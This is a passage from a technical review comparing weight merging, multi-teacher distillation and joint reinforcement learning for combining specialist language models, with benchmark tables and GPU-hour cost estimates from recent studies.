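MiMo-V2-Flash follows the basic recipe. Gao and colleagues report that its developers trained specialists from one fine-tuned model, then distilled them by routing each prompt to the teacher for its domain. They also report that DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers and that Kimi K3 has nine, defined by domain and by how long the model should reason. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

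These systems differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* that most large systems compare only the probability of the token the student chose, whereas DeepSeek-V4 compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary. In their tests, 50 updates with the chosen token alone raised the average score by 0.5 points. Comparing the student's 16 most likely tokens, or the whole vocabulary, raised it by 1.7 to 2.0 points.

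Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from twelve teachers into a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. Three teachers cover reasoning, five cover software agents and tool use, and the other four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge). The student generates one response per prompt and is trained only to reduce its divergence from the teacher, with no added reward. Upstage accepts that this gives up a chance to surpass the teachers, but argues that each teacher's probabilities already reflect the reward it was trained on.

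Upstage describes the hardware problems of distilling from twelve teachers but doesn't report GPU-hours. Each teacher takes up about 500 gigabytes in 16-bit weights, so all twelve take up about 6 terabytes. The system keeps them in ordinary memory and loads one at a time onto dedicated GPUs, grouping responses by teacher to reduce swapping. Only one teacher scores each response, so adding teachers increases memory use but not the amount of scoring.

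Sending a probability for each of the 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary at every position would take too much memory and bandwidth. The teacher instead sends the 4,096 numbers that its last layer turns into probabilities, and the student's GPUs finish the calculation in small pieces.

Upstage compares Solar Open 2 with other developers' models, not with its own specialists or a jointly trained version. The model is evidence that distillation from twelve teachers is workable at this size, but its benchmark scores do not show how much of each teacher's skill it retained.

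### Branch and Consolidate

Liang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, measured what the student keeps. They started from an internal checkpoint based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. They trained six specialists from it, each with large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The specialists cover instruction following, visual perception, business tasks that require tools, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning in a specialised domain.

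The main measure is the recovery rate, the share of the specialists' average gain over the starting checkpoint that a combined model keeps. The checkpoint averaged 70.10 points, and the specialists, each scored in its own domain, averaged 73.67.

| Method | Average score | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of all weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
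| Plain on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Open-MOPD's balancing of domains | 72.57 | 69.2% |
| IM-MOPD, which merges repeatedly during distillation | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Branch and Consolidate, main stage | 73.36 | 91.3% |
| Branch and Consolidate, full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |

Plain distillation did worse than TIES, which needs no training. It even lowered the score on business tasks with tools from 72.90 to 69.26. The full recipe makes four changes to it:

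- The student starts from an equal average of the checkpoint and the six specialists.
- Training concentrates on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the original checkpoint does not. After a quarter of the run, prompts that the student failed come back until it answers them correctly.
- A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as a seventh teacher, on prompts the original checkpoint could already answer. Like a KL penalty, it limits how far the student drifts.
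- Every teacher has equal weight in the loss, however long its responses are.

The student's general reasoning score was still well below the specialist's, so the team added a refinement stage in which they averaged that specialist into the student again and trained for ten more updates. This raised the student's general reasoning score from 76.76 to 78.90, close to the specialist's 79.22. Its business understanding and domain reasoning scores each fell by slightly less than a point.

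Removing parts of the recipe shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the main stage | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the original checkpoint | 71.4% |
| Use random prompts | 77.4% |
| Weight every token equally | 60.7% |
| Remove the frozen teacher | 60.8% |
| Compare only the chosen token | 72.6% |
| Reverse the direction of the KL divergence | 44.6% |

These percentages make small differences look large. The specialists' average gain was only 3.57 points, so a change of 0.1 points in the average score moves the recovery rate by almost three percentage points. The refinement stage adds 5.7 percentage points to the recovery rate by raising the average score 0.21 points. Liang and colleagues give no margins of error. The lead of almost two points over TIES is much less likely to be noise than the differences among the best methods.

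They repeated the test on a public model, Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on reasoning examples, with specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and instruction following. The full recipe recovered 97.5% of the specialists' overall gain, compared with 94.1% for IM-MOPD, 71.0% for plain distillation and 26.1% for averaging. Tool use raised the full recipe's overall figure because it accounts for almost half of the specialists' total gain, and the student's score there rose from 5.3 to 69.3, above the specialist's 66.7. The student kept only about 70% of the specialist's gain in medicine and about 84% in law.

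### What the 585 GPU-hours cover

The main stage of the industrial run took 550 H100 GPU-hours and refinement took 35, both counted up to the checkpoint the team selected. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total is about $1,750. This covers only the added compute for a developer who already has the six specialists. The cost appendix gives no figure for training them, and the experiments include no jointly trained model, so the results don't show whether training and combining specialists takes less compute than one joint run.

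They also show that a FLOP count can badly underestimate the GPU time such a run takes. The main stage used about 42,000 new prompts, and the starting checkpoint's responses averaged about 3,000 tokens across the six domains. With 3 billion active parameters, the 10N formula gives about 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, or 2.7 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Repeated prompts could nearly double that, and images and video would add more, but the total would still be far below 550 GPU-hours. Slow generation, tool calls and moving teachers in and out of GPU memory probably take much of the remaining time.

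### Why a merged start helps

Starting from the average instead of the original checkpoint added 19.9 percentage points to the recovery rate, although the average alone recovered only 24.1%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to token overlap. At each position in the student's response, they take the 32 tokens with the highest probability under the student and the 32 with the highest probability under the teacher, and measure what share appear on both lists. For general reasoning, starting from the average raised the overlap from 68.8% to 75.3%. Across the six domains, the overlap rose by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

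The gradient of the loss explains why overlap matters. Let p_v and q_v be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, and z_v the student's logit. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_v}=p_v\left(\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}-\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The student's probability multiplies the whole expression, so a token that the student gives a very low probability gets almost no gradient, however likely the teacher makes it. Suppose there are two tokens and the teacher gives one of them 90%. If the student gives that token 0.1%, the gradient on its logit has a size of 0.009. If the student gives it 5%, the size is 0.24, about 27 times as large. Averaging the weights first can raise the student's probability for the specialists' preferred tokens enough that distillation has a useful gradient to raise it further.

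Higher overlap does not guarantee a better result. Random prompts produced higher overlap than selected ones but lower recovery, probably because the student's predictions already agreed with the teacher's on most of them. Before distillation, TIES produced a better model than plain averaging, but starting from that model led to lower recovery after the main stage (86.7%). In the public test, averaging slightly lowered the overlap with the finance specialist, which had stayed close to the starting model. Liang and colleagues therefore advise measuring the overlap with and without merging before choosing a starting point.

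Chang and colleagues tested the starting point more directly. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, which handles images and text, into five specialists, one each for science problems, visual questions, documents, computer interfaces and physical scenes. They then distilled these specialists into different starting models. Their equal merge randomly drops part of each task vector and scales up the rest. A model that matched the best specialist in every domain would score 70.9.

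| Starting model | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Supervised training on all domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Best single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with tuned coefficients | 68.5 | 69.8 |

The original model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7, about the merged model's starting score. At 1.8 GPU-hours per update, that would take about 355 H200 GPU-hours, while 50 updates from the merged model took 89. Tuning the merge coefficients raised the initial score, but the advantage was gone after 50 updates.

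Merging alone did far more here than in Liang and colleagues' industrial test, closing 74% of the gap between the original model and the best specialists. Two of the five specialists had already been fine-tuned on data from several domains, so some of the combining had happened before the merge. In a second test with four narrower specialists, the merged start also did better, with a lead of 1.4 points over the best specialist after 100 updates.

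The 89 GPU-hours cover one successful run with a known recipe. Chang and colleagues used more than 60,000 GPU-hours for over 150 experiments, and a developer with different specialists might have to repeat some of that search.

### Balancing the teachers

Three teachers trained for separate subjects could still disagree about ordinary words, and Gao and colleagues tested whether such disagreements hold the student back. On average, two teachers' probabilities for the same token differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the most disputed tokens from the loss lowered the overall score by 0.5 to 0.75 points, so they concluded that disagreement was unlikely to be the main problem.

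Response length mattered more. Mathematics and coding responses averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following responses averaged 409, so instruction following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens in the loss. It also fell furthest short of what a student could learn from that domain's teacher alone. Giving each domain a third of the loss raised the overall score from 28.05 to 29.22, almost entirely by improving instruction following.

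Open-MOPD adds two more corrections. It recalculates the student's probabilities when several updates reuse the same responses, and it gives more weight to domains where the student is still far from its teacher. When the team instead gave more weight to domains where the gap was small, the weights kept growing as those domains improved, and training collapsed at step 74.

Chang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about these corrections. When they started from their merged model, removing all three raised the score from 68.5 to 69.0. A stronger starting model may leave less imbalance to correct, but this can explain at most part of the difference, because Liang and colleagues also started from a merged model and lost 30.6 percentage points of recovery when they weighted every token equally. Their domains differed fivefold in response length, and the domain with the most tokens,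 business tasks with tools, got worse. A developer can watch each domain's score during training and rebalance the loss if one falls behind.

### Comparisons with joint reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning on all three domains together. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with joint training on four kinds of logic and number puzzles. They combined four 4-billion-parameter specialists into an 8-billion-parameter student. The two columns show scores from different tests, so scores should only be compared within a column.

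| Policy | Open-MOPD | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 25.67 | 5.04 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 28.05 | 43.10 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 28.96 | 47.68 |
| Task arithmetic | 30.46 | – |
| The paper's own method | 31.24 | 58.77 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 32.35 | 44.65 |

Joint training did better than plain distillation in both studies but worse than the improved methods. In the Open-MOPD experiment, joint training recovered 49.3% of the specialists' gain, compared with 83.4% for the improved distillation. Gao and colleagues do not state the joint run's training budget, so more steps might have closed the gap. Their task-arithmetic merge recovered 71.7%, also more than the joint run. A developer with these three specialists could therefore get within 0.8 points of Open-MOPD's result without further training.

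Park and colleagues controlled the budget more tightly, giving every method the same starting student, prompts and number of responses, and 300 updates. Plain distillation improved quickly and then levelled off near the specialists' scores. This is expected because its objective trains the student to match the specialists, which makes a smaller teacher a poor target for a student that could do better.

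Reverse distillation keeps the verifiable reward as the objective and uses the teacher only to speed up learning. At each token, it compares the teacher with the checkpoint the teacher started from and finds the direction d in which training changed the teacher's logits. It then enlarges the part of the student's own reward gradient g that lies along this direction:

$$\tilde g = g+\lambda\,(d^{\top}g)\,d$$

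If g is (2, 1), d is (1, 0) and λ is 0.5, the new gradient is (3, 1). If the reward favours the opposite direction and g is (−2, 1), the new gradient is (−3, 1), so the student moves away from the teacher faster. When g is zero, the new gradient is also zero, so the teacher cannot pull the student away from a policy that the reward alone would leave unchanged.

The student reached the specialists' level with 55% fewer updates than joint training and later surpassed all four. The scores in the table are averages over five checkpoints, so they reflect learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy. The method also needs responses within a group to receive different rewards. When a smaller student gave almost only invalid answers, most groups had identical rewards, so the teacher had no differences to enlarge in those groups.

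Distillation saves less compute, or none, if the specialists must first be trained. Running the teacher and its starting checkpoint adds about 25% to the compute per token for an 8-billion-parameter student. Even with this overhead, the student reaches the specialists' level using about 56% of the compute of joint training. But if each of the four teachers needed 150 updates of the same size, training them would take as much compute as 300 updates of the student, the length of the whole joint run.

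*To Mix or To Merge* remains the more useful comparison for total compute, since it reports GPU-hours for both routes.

### Reusing the specialists' own responses

A developer can skip the generation step by training the student on responses that the specialists have already generated. Ordinary fine-tuning on these responses takes 6N FLOPs per token instead of 10N, processes all tokens in parallel and needs no teacher in memory. The developer can also discard wrong answers before training.

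Liang and colleagues tested this by having each finished specialist write two responses per prompt and fine-tuning the student on the correct ones. In the industrial test, this recovered only 10.7% of the specialists' gain. Training the student to match the specialists' probabilities on one unfiltered response per prompt recovered 24.2%, and plain on-policy distillation recovered 30.0%. On the public model, the same kind of matching recovered 51.8%, and on-policy distillation recovered 71.0%.

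Starting from a merged model did not remove the penalty for training on fixed teacher responses. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, this training raised the merged model's score from 67.6 to 68.6, while training on the student's own responses raised it to 69.8. Using fixed responses takes less compute, but it produced a little under half of the improvement.

Training on fixed responses may lose less when the specialists have stayed close to their shared checkpoint. Chang and colleagues cite *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), which found that this method, when well tuned, matched on-policy distillation for text specialists from one base model. Liang and colleagues suggest that such specialists are an easy case, because reinforcement learning in a single domain usually changes a model less than the long pipelines that produced their own specialists.

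A developer could even avoid generating new responses by reusing those logged during the specialists' reinforcement learning runs. But earlier, weaker versions of each specialist wrote many of those responses, so results from finished specialists may not apply to them. The developer would at least want to keep only the later responses that passed the check, and compare the resulting model with one trained in a short on-policy run.

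### Two teachers for the same prompt

All of these methods assign each prompt to one teacher. That suits mathematics and coding, but helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same response. If a dangerous request arrives as a coding prompt, the student is trained to imitate the coding specialist. A student that does so perfectly will also copy any loss of caution caused by the specialist's training.

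For a 70/30 weighting, a developer could have both specialists score every response and minimise a weighted sum of the two divergences:

$$0.7\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{help}})+0.3\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{harm}})$$

The product rule from the previous section, applied to whole responses, minimises this sum. If the specialists were ideal and shared the same β, the student would therefore learn the optimal policy for the weighted reward.

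The usual token-level loss does not quite achieve this, because it holds the response so far fixed and leaves out how the next token affects later disagreement between the teachers. Its optimum is therefore the token-by-token mixture that multi-objective decoding produces, with the same errors. Correcting them would require penalizing each token for later divergence, much as reinforcement learning credits each action with later rewards.

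With two teachers, training the student takes 12N per token, the same as critic-free reinforcement learning with a reward model, so distillation saves compute over retraining only if it needs fewer responses. Each new weighting needs another student. Serving users with the student instead of both specialists saves 2N per generated token, which offsets the training compute once the student has generated six times as many tokens as it trained on.

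Evidence on preference objectives is scarce. Gao and colleagues and Park and colleagues used only verifiable rewards, and Chang and colleagues had no preference domain. Liang and colleagues scored some open-ended tasks, such as image captions, against written criteria, but they did not test objectives that conflict. Solar Open 2 is the exception, with teachers for human preference and safety. Upstage says it trained its specialists with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it does not explain how a check could verify human preference or report how closely the student matches either teacher.

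## When combining uses less compute

Averaging, mixing and distilling all start from specialist models, which someone has to train first. Combining saves compute only if the specialists already exist or the developer uses each one enough to offset the compute spent training it.

### Counting the runs

Suppose a developer wants policies for P weightings of K objectives, and any preference-training run takes the same compute C, whether it trains a specialist or a policy for a mixed weighting. Retraining then takes PC. Combining takes mC for the m specialists that do not exist yet, plus three other amounts. S is the compute for finding good coefficients, F is any further training for each mix (such as a distillation run), and e is the extra compute per token when several models generate together. If the policies process T tokens in use, combining takes less compute when

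$$mC+S+PF+eT\;<\;PC$$

For weight averaging, F and e are zero, so the condition becomes P > m + S/C. If the search uses less compute than one training run, a developer with three objectives and no specialists starts to save compute at the fourth weighting. A developer who already has all three specialists saves compute from the first.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) counts runs the same way. It also describes Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups that trains its specialists on skewed mixes of the rewards instead of single rewards. This can give better averages for the same number of runs.

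The right-hand side assumes a separate training run for each weighting. A conditioned model needs only one run to cover every weighting, so a developer who can train such a model will rarely save compute by training K new specialists.

### The compute for choosing coefficients

Take three 8-billion-parameter specialists and coefficients in steps of 0.1, which gives 66 candidate mixes. If each candidate answers 1,000 prompts with 500 tokens per answer, generation takes

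$$66\times1{,}000\times500\times2N\approx5.3\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Scoring the answers with one reward model of the same size takes the same amount of compute again. This brings the total to about 0.7 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, over a quarter of the compute for the example DPO run. Using three separate reward models would double the total. The averaging itself takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

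The developer runs this search once, however many weightings follow. Each candidate gets an average score on each objective, and the best candidate for any user is the one with the highest sum of those scores under that user's weights. Retraining with DPO for each of the 66 weightings would take about 178 GPU-hours, while training three specialists and running the search would take about 9. The winning candidates need to be tested again on new prompts, because the best of 66 noisy scores is probably too high.

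A test response takes 4N per token to generate and score, and a DPO pair takes 16N for each token of sequence length. With equal lengths, the search takes less compute than one DPO run if it uses fewer than four test responses per training pair. In the example, that limit is 240 candidates. A full grid for five objectives has 1,001 candidates and would take as much compute as about four DPO runs.

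The search takes a smaller amount of compute relative to training for reasoning models, because their training uses far more. If answers are 8,793 tokens long and a script checks them, testing 66 candidates on 1,000 prompts takes about 9.3×10¹⁸ FLOP, which is under 3% of the compute used in the earlier example of reinforcement learning with long answers.

Published comparisons often leave out the compute used to search for the best average. Rame and colleagues gave each user the best of 11 averages but counted only the training runs. The omission is small for two objectives. In the DPO example, testing 11 candidates adds less than 5% of the compute of one training run.

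Developers can also avoid a full grid search. Cohere's report on its model *Command A* (2025) describes a search that began with coefficients chosen by hand. The team raised a specialist's coefficient when performance in its domain lagged, then tried small changes around the best mix so far. A higher coefficient usually helped in that specialist's domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict. Developers therefore need to test every candidate in all domains.

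More elaborate merging methods have more settings to tune. *MergeBench* (2025) timed merges of 3-billion-parameter Llama models and found that tuning on validation data could take up most of the total time. TIES and DARE, which randomly drops part of each task vector and scales up the rest, took longest because each has two settings. Some merges also take noticeable time without tuning. *HR-Merge* (2026) reports about 22 minutes for a merge of 8-billion-parameter models, which involved decomposing 548 weight matrices.

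In an extreme case, *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merged small encoders, which output a decision in one pass instead of writing text. Training one specialist took about five minutes, and testing one merged model took about one minute. The team tested 156 merged models, which took as long as about 30 training runs. The team concludes that merging many candidates takes less compute than retraining if a developer already has an evaluation suite, and that without one a merge is a guess. Retrained models need an evaluation suite too, so building one adds to the compute for both methods, but the number of models the developer has to test differs.

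*αTransfer* (2026) proposes running the search on smaller models to reduce its compute. In the DPO example, this would increase the total. Testing the 66 candidates with 1-billion-parameter models and an equally small reward model would save about 0.24 of a run, but training three small specialists for the purpose would take 0.375 of a run. The method makes more sense when the search covers hundreds of candidates or when small specialists already exist.

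Another option is to learn the coefficients by gradient descent. *CoMerge* (2026) did this for five specialists based on Llama 3.1 8B, training 1,445 coefficients on preference pairs. This training took 38.3 GPU-minutes, compared with 95.9 for full DPO on the same pairs, and reached almost the same score. Neither figure includes generating the preference pairs or evaluating the checkpoints, so the saving of just under one GPU-hour could be a small part of the total compute.

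### The compute for running several models

Mixing the predictions of K models adds 2N(K−1) FLOP for every token. Setting this extra compute equal to one DPO run gives the number of tokens at which retraining pays for itself:

$$T=\frac{16NLD}{2N(K-1)}=\frac{8LD}{K-1}$$

N cancels, so for the same data, T is the same for small and large models. With sequences of 500 tokens, 60,000 pairs and three specialists, T is 120 million tokens. A service that writes 10,000 responses of 500 tokens a day reaches that total in 24 days. After that, a retrained policy for that weighting uses less total compute, even if training the specialists used none.

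PPO with a critic raises the threshold to 300 million tokens. Prompts also count toward it, because every specialist has to process them. If prompts are as long as responses, a service reaches the threshold after half as many responses. For the reasoning example, the threshold is about 10.6 billion tokens, or only 1.2 million answers of 8,793 tokens each.

If the developer must also train the K specialists, mixing takes less compute only while

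$$T<(P-K)\,\frac{8LD}{K-1}$$

With three objectives, that allows about 7.6 billion tokens across all users for 66 weightings, and none for three or fewer. Mixing suits a service with many weightings and little traffic for each, or a trial period in which the developer learns which weightings people want before retraining for the popular ones.

### A test with five domains

The formulas assume that every run takes the same compute, but real runs vary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, started from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used GRPO with verifiable rewards to train specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. They combined the specialists in two ways, by merging them and by distilling them into one student, and also trained another model on all five domains together. They measured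 the GPU-hours each route used.

| GPU-hours | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 3,042 | 3,138 |
| Distillation alone | 741 | 899 |
| Specialists and distillation | 5,960 | 5,569 |

Training the specialists and distilling them took 2.0 times as many GPU-hours as joint training for the 4B model and 1.8 times as many for the 8B model. When the specialists already existed, distillation took about a quarter as many GPU-hours as joint training. Merging the weights took only minutes, so training the specialists and merging them took 1.7 times (4B) and 1.5 times (8B) as many GPU-hours as joint training.

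Suppose a developer wanted several models with different mixes of the five domains, and each further mix took as much compute as the first. Distillation, including training the specialists, would match the total compute of training again at 5,220/(3,042 − 741) = 2.3 mixes for the 4B model and 2.1 for the 8B model, so it would use less from the third mix. Merging would use less from the second. However, few developers need three mixes of mathematics and coding, because one policy can be good at both. Developers need many weightings mainly when preferences conflict, and this experiment did not include conflicting preferences.

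The GPU-hours would mean little if the cheaper models were much worse. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, and separately the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following on which the methods differed much more than they did on average:

| Policy | 4B average | 8B average | 4B IFBench | 8B IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
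| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 42.8 |

The three methods' average scores are within 1.4 points of each other. Only distillation kept nearly all of the gain in instruction following, so the extra 741 or 899 GPU-hours do benefit a developer who cares about that domain.

Joint training took fewer GPU-hours mainly because it ran for fewer steps. The specialists trained for 300 steps each, 1,500 in total, while the joint run stopped at 800. Both used 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, so the specialists trained on about 3.1 million responses and the joint model on about 1.6 million. Distillation used only about 317,000 responses, with four per prompt. At the same GPU-hours per step, a joint run of 1,500 steps would have taken about 5,700 GPU-hours for the 4B model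 and 5,900 for the 8B model, more than the specialists took.

The saving depends on whether a model learns more from a step of joint training than from a step of separate training. It did in mathematics, where the 8B joint model scored 45.7 and 47.2 on two years of a competition, compared with 39.2 and 39.9 for the specialist, although it saw only two thirds as many mathematics problems. Practice in science and coding apparently helped. Instruction following did not benefit in the same way. The joint model saw about half as many instruction-following prompts as the specialist and scored lower on IFBench, by 9.2 points at 4B and 4.9 at 8B. More of these prompts would probably narrow the gap, but they would also reduce the saving.

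### How much the merging method matters

Wu and colleagues also trained every specialist as a low-rank adapter and tried several ways of merging each set. These are the average scores:

| Merging method | 4B, full weights | 8B, full weights | 4B, adapters | 8B, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 58.7 | 43.9 | 59.1 | 44.8 |
| SCE | 59.9 | 46.1 | – | – |
| TIES | 61.7 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 45.0 |
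| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 53.7 | 62.7 | 52.8 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 63.8 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| Adapters stacked into a larger one | – | – | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Adapters summed, then reduced in rank | – | – | 62.1 | 51.5 |

SCE weights each task vector by the size of its changes and drops changes whose sign differs from the majority. Adapters saved little training time, because generating responses takes up most of the time in each step.

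An equal average of the full-weight specialists kept only 25% of their gain for the 4B model and 16% for the 8B model, while task arithmetic kept nearly all of it. This is mostly because the team's version of task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by 0.6, whereas an equal average multiplies it by 0.2. Merging therefore still takes some compute, because developers need to search for the right scale. The team tested different scales on the same benchmarks it used for the final scores, which may slightly inflate the results for task arithmetic.

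The scale also affects how much compute the merged model uses when it runs. As the scale rose from 0.3 to 1.0 on the 8B model, the average response grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens, which takes about 3.6 times as much compute to generate. This model can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and at larger scales it wrote one even when its prompt format turned reasoning off. The share of responses with such a chain rose from almost none to about 66%. The team chose 0.6 to limit the effect. In a busy service, a few hundred extra tokens per response could use more compute than the merge saved, so it makes sense to compare response lengths as well as scores when searching for a scale.

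### Equal numbers of steps

*To Mix or To Merge* used an almost identical design but longer runs. Its five specialists trained for 400 steps each and took 15,779 GPU-hours in total. The joint run took 10,051 GPU-hours for 1,000 steps, and distillation took 1,452. Distillation therefore uses less total compute than joint training by the second mix instead of the third. The final models again scored similarly, averaging 61.6 over nine benchmarks for distillation, 61.2 for joint training and 61.0 for a TIES merge.

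The same study compared the two routes with about the same number of steps. When each domain got only 200 steps of separate training, the joint run of 1,000 steps did better by an average of 4.15 points. This is good evidence for joint training when no specialists exist and the budget is fixed, but it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and from domains where training on one mostly improved performance on the others.

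Joint training did make the model worse at judging its own solutions, which the benchmark scores don't measure. On a test of whether each model could tell if its own worked solutions were correct, the model before reinforcement learning scored 83.3, the merged model 82.3 and the distilled one 81.0, but the jointly trained model scored 58.1. A developer who wants the model to check its own work might reasonably spend the compute on the specialists.

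### A test with learned rewards

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the GPU-hours used to train Llama-2 7B on an assistant task with two preference reward models. For each weighting of the two rewards, the paper's own method picks about 100 responses that score near the Pareto front, fine-tunes a model on them, and repeats this once with newly generated responses.

| Method | Weightings | GPU-hours |
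|---|---|---|
| Retraining with PPO | 5 | 2,273 |
| MODPO | 5 | 514 |
| Two PPO specialists, for averaging or mixing | 11 | 924 |
| RiC, conditioned on rewards | 11 | 132 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 56 |

If three extra PPO runs account for the difference between 2,273 and 924 GPU-hours, each run took about 450, and the remaining 24 of the 924 went to a stage the runs shared. Training two specialists therefore takes as much compute as retraining for two weightings, and averaging them saves compute from the third weighting onward. This fits the formula for K = 2. The 924 GPU-hours cover only training, not the search for coefficients or, for mixing, running the second model alongside the first.

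The comparison changes if retraining uses an algorithm that needs less compute. MODPO took about 103 GPU-hours per weighting, so training two PPO specialists uses as much compute as training nine MODPO policies. A fair comparison would use specialists trained with DPO. Each should take about as long to train as a MODPO policy, which would bring the break-even point back to two or three weightings.

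ParetoHqD reduces the compute for each extra weighting further, to about 0.8 GPU-hours. Generating new responses took 83.5% of its GPU-hours, but this step is needed only once for all weightings. With so little compute needed per weighting, there is little reason to average models, though the developer ends up with a separate model for every weighting. As with RiC, "70/30" means something different here than it does for a retrained model.

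Gu and colleagues report better trade-offs for their method than for all the others. That ranking may be unreliable, because between 31% and 50% of the responses from the three PPO-based methods were repetitive or extremely short, which suggests that the PPO runs had gone wrong. The GPU-hours are still a useful guide to how much compute such runs use.

### Training in parallel

Training specialists at the same time shortens the wait but does not reduce the compute. On the 32 GPUs that Wu and colleagues used, training the 4B specialists one after another and then distilling them would take about 186 hours, while joint training would take about 95. With five such clusters, all the specialists would be ready after 57 hours, because the mathematics specialist takes that long, and distillation would bring the total to 80. This saves 15 hours compared with joint training on one cluster but uses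 almost twice the GPU-hours. A joint run can also use more GPUs, so the time saved may be smaller in practice.

*Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) reports the same pattern for adapters trained on separate languages. Parallel training cut the initial training time by 35%, from 3.4 hours to 2.2, but cut the cost only from $113 to $107. The saving was larger when the English data changed, because the team could retrain one adapter for $31.50, while the combined model needed a full run for $119.70.

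Training specialists separately also reduces the compute lost when a run fails. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, two attempts at the joint run for the 4B model would take 6,084 GPU-hours, slightly more than specialists and distillation together. Repeating one failed specialist run would take between 412 GPU-hours (instruction following) and 1,824 (mathematics). *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* argues for merging on these grounds. Its team tried different starting checkpoints, domain proportions and batch schedules for joint training, and expects to repeat that search whenever it adds a capability. With merging, a new capability needs one new specialist and a search over merging coefficients.

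### Adding objectives over time

Suppose new domains arrive one at a time and the developer wants an up-to-date model after each arrival. If one domain takes c GPU-hours to train, merging takes Kc after K arrivals. Retraining on everything so far takes c, then 2c, then 3c, which adds up to

$$\frac{K(K+1)}{2}\,c$$

*MeMo* (2026) applies this to models that memorise collections of documents, where training on one collection takes about 24 GPU-hours. After ten collections have arrived, merging would have taken 240 GPU-hours and repeated retraining 1,320. The gap is this large only if the developer retrains after every arrival. A developer who can wait for all ten collections needs a single run of 240 GPU-hours, the same as merging. In the paper's test with two collections, a TIES merge trailed full retraining by 11.0% in one configuration.

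*Merge to Learn* (2024) looked at a smaller change, adding scientific skills to a general assistant based on Llama 2 7B. Training a new task vector and merging it in took about 4% as many steps as retraining on the general and scientific data together. The merged model was as good at science as the retrained one and slightly worse at general tasks. Continuing to train the assistant on scientific data made it slightly better at science than merging did, but it scored over 13 points lower on general tasks and took more than twice as many steps. The 4% leaves out the assistant's original training, which is right for a developer who already has one.

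Developers who expect to add more specialists should keep every specialist's weights. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) added specialists to a merged 4-billion-parameter model one at a time, without access to the earlier ones. With three merging methods, the final models scored between 12% and 22% lower on average than merges of all five specialists at once. Storing a specialist of that size takes about 8 gigabytes in 16-bit weights, which is a small expense for avoiding such a loss.

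### Specialists that already exist

Compute already spent on specialists can't be recovered, so only the specialists that still need training count toward the comparison. In Wu and colleagues' 4B experiment, a developer who lacked only the mathematics specialist would need 1,824 + 741 = 2,565 GPU-hours to train it and distil all five, less than the 3,042 for joint training. If the coding specialist were also missing, the total would be 4,000 GPU-hours, more than joint training.

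A team that is still deciding whether to train five specialists should count the full 5,220 GPU-hours, unless it would train them anyway.

Having already spent a lot of compute does not make a merged model better, either. Cai and colleagues trained their five specialists with supervised fine-tuning on the 4-billion-parameter model, then combined them by task arithmetic in 0.62 minutes. The merged model kept 91% of the specialists' scores on average but only 47% in tool use, about the same as specialists that had not been trained on it. Distillation took about 10 hours and kept all of the tool-use score, though only 71% in science. The student model had already learned most of its tool use in an earlier fine-tuning run on 70% of the specialists' data, which took additional compute. For a developer whose product depends on tool use, the relevant compute is the 10 hours of distillation plus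 that earlier run, however little the merge takes.

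## Evidence from helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

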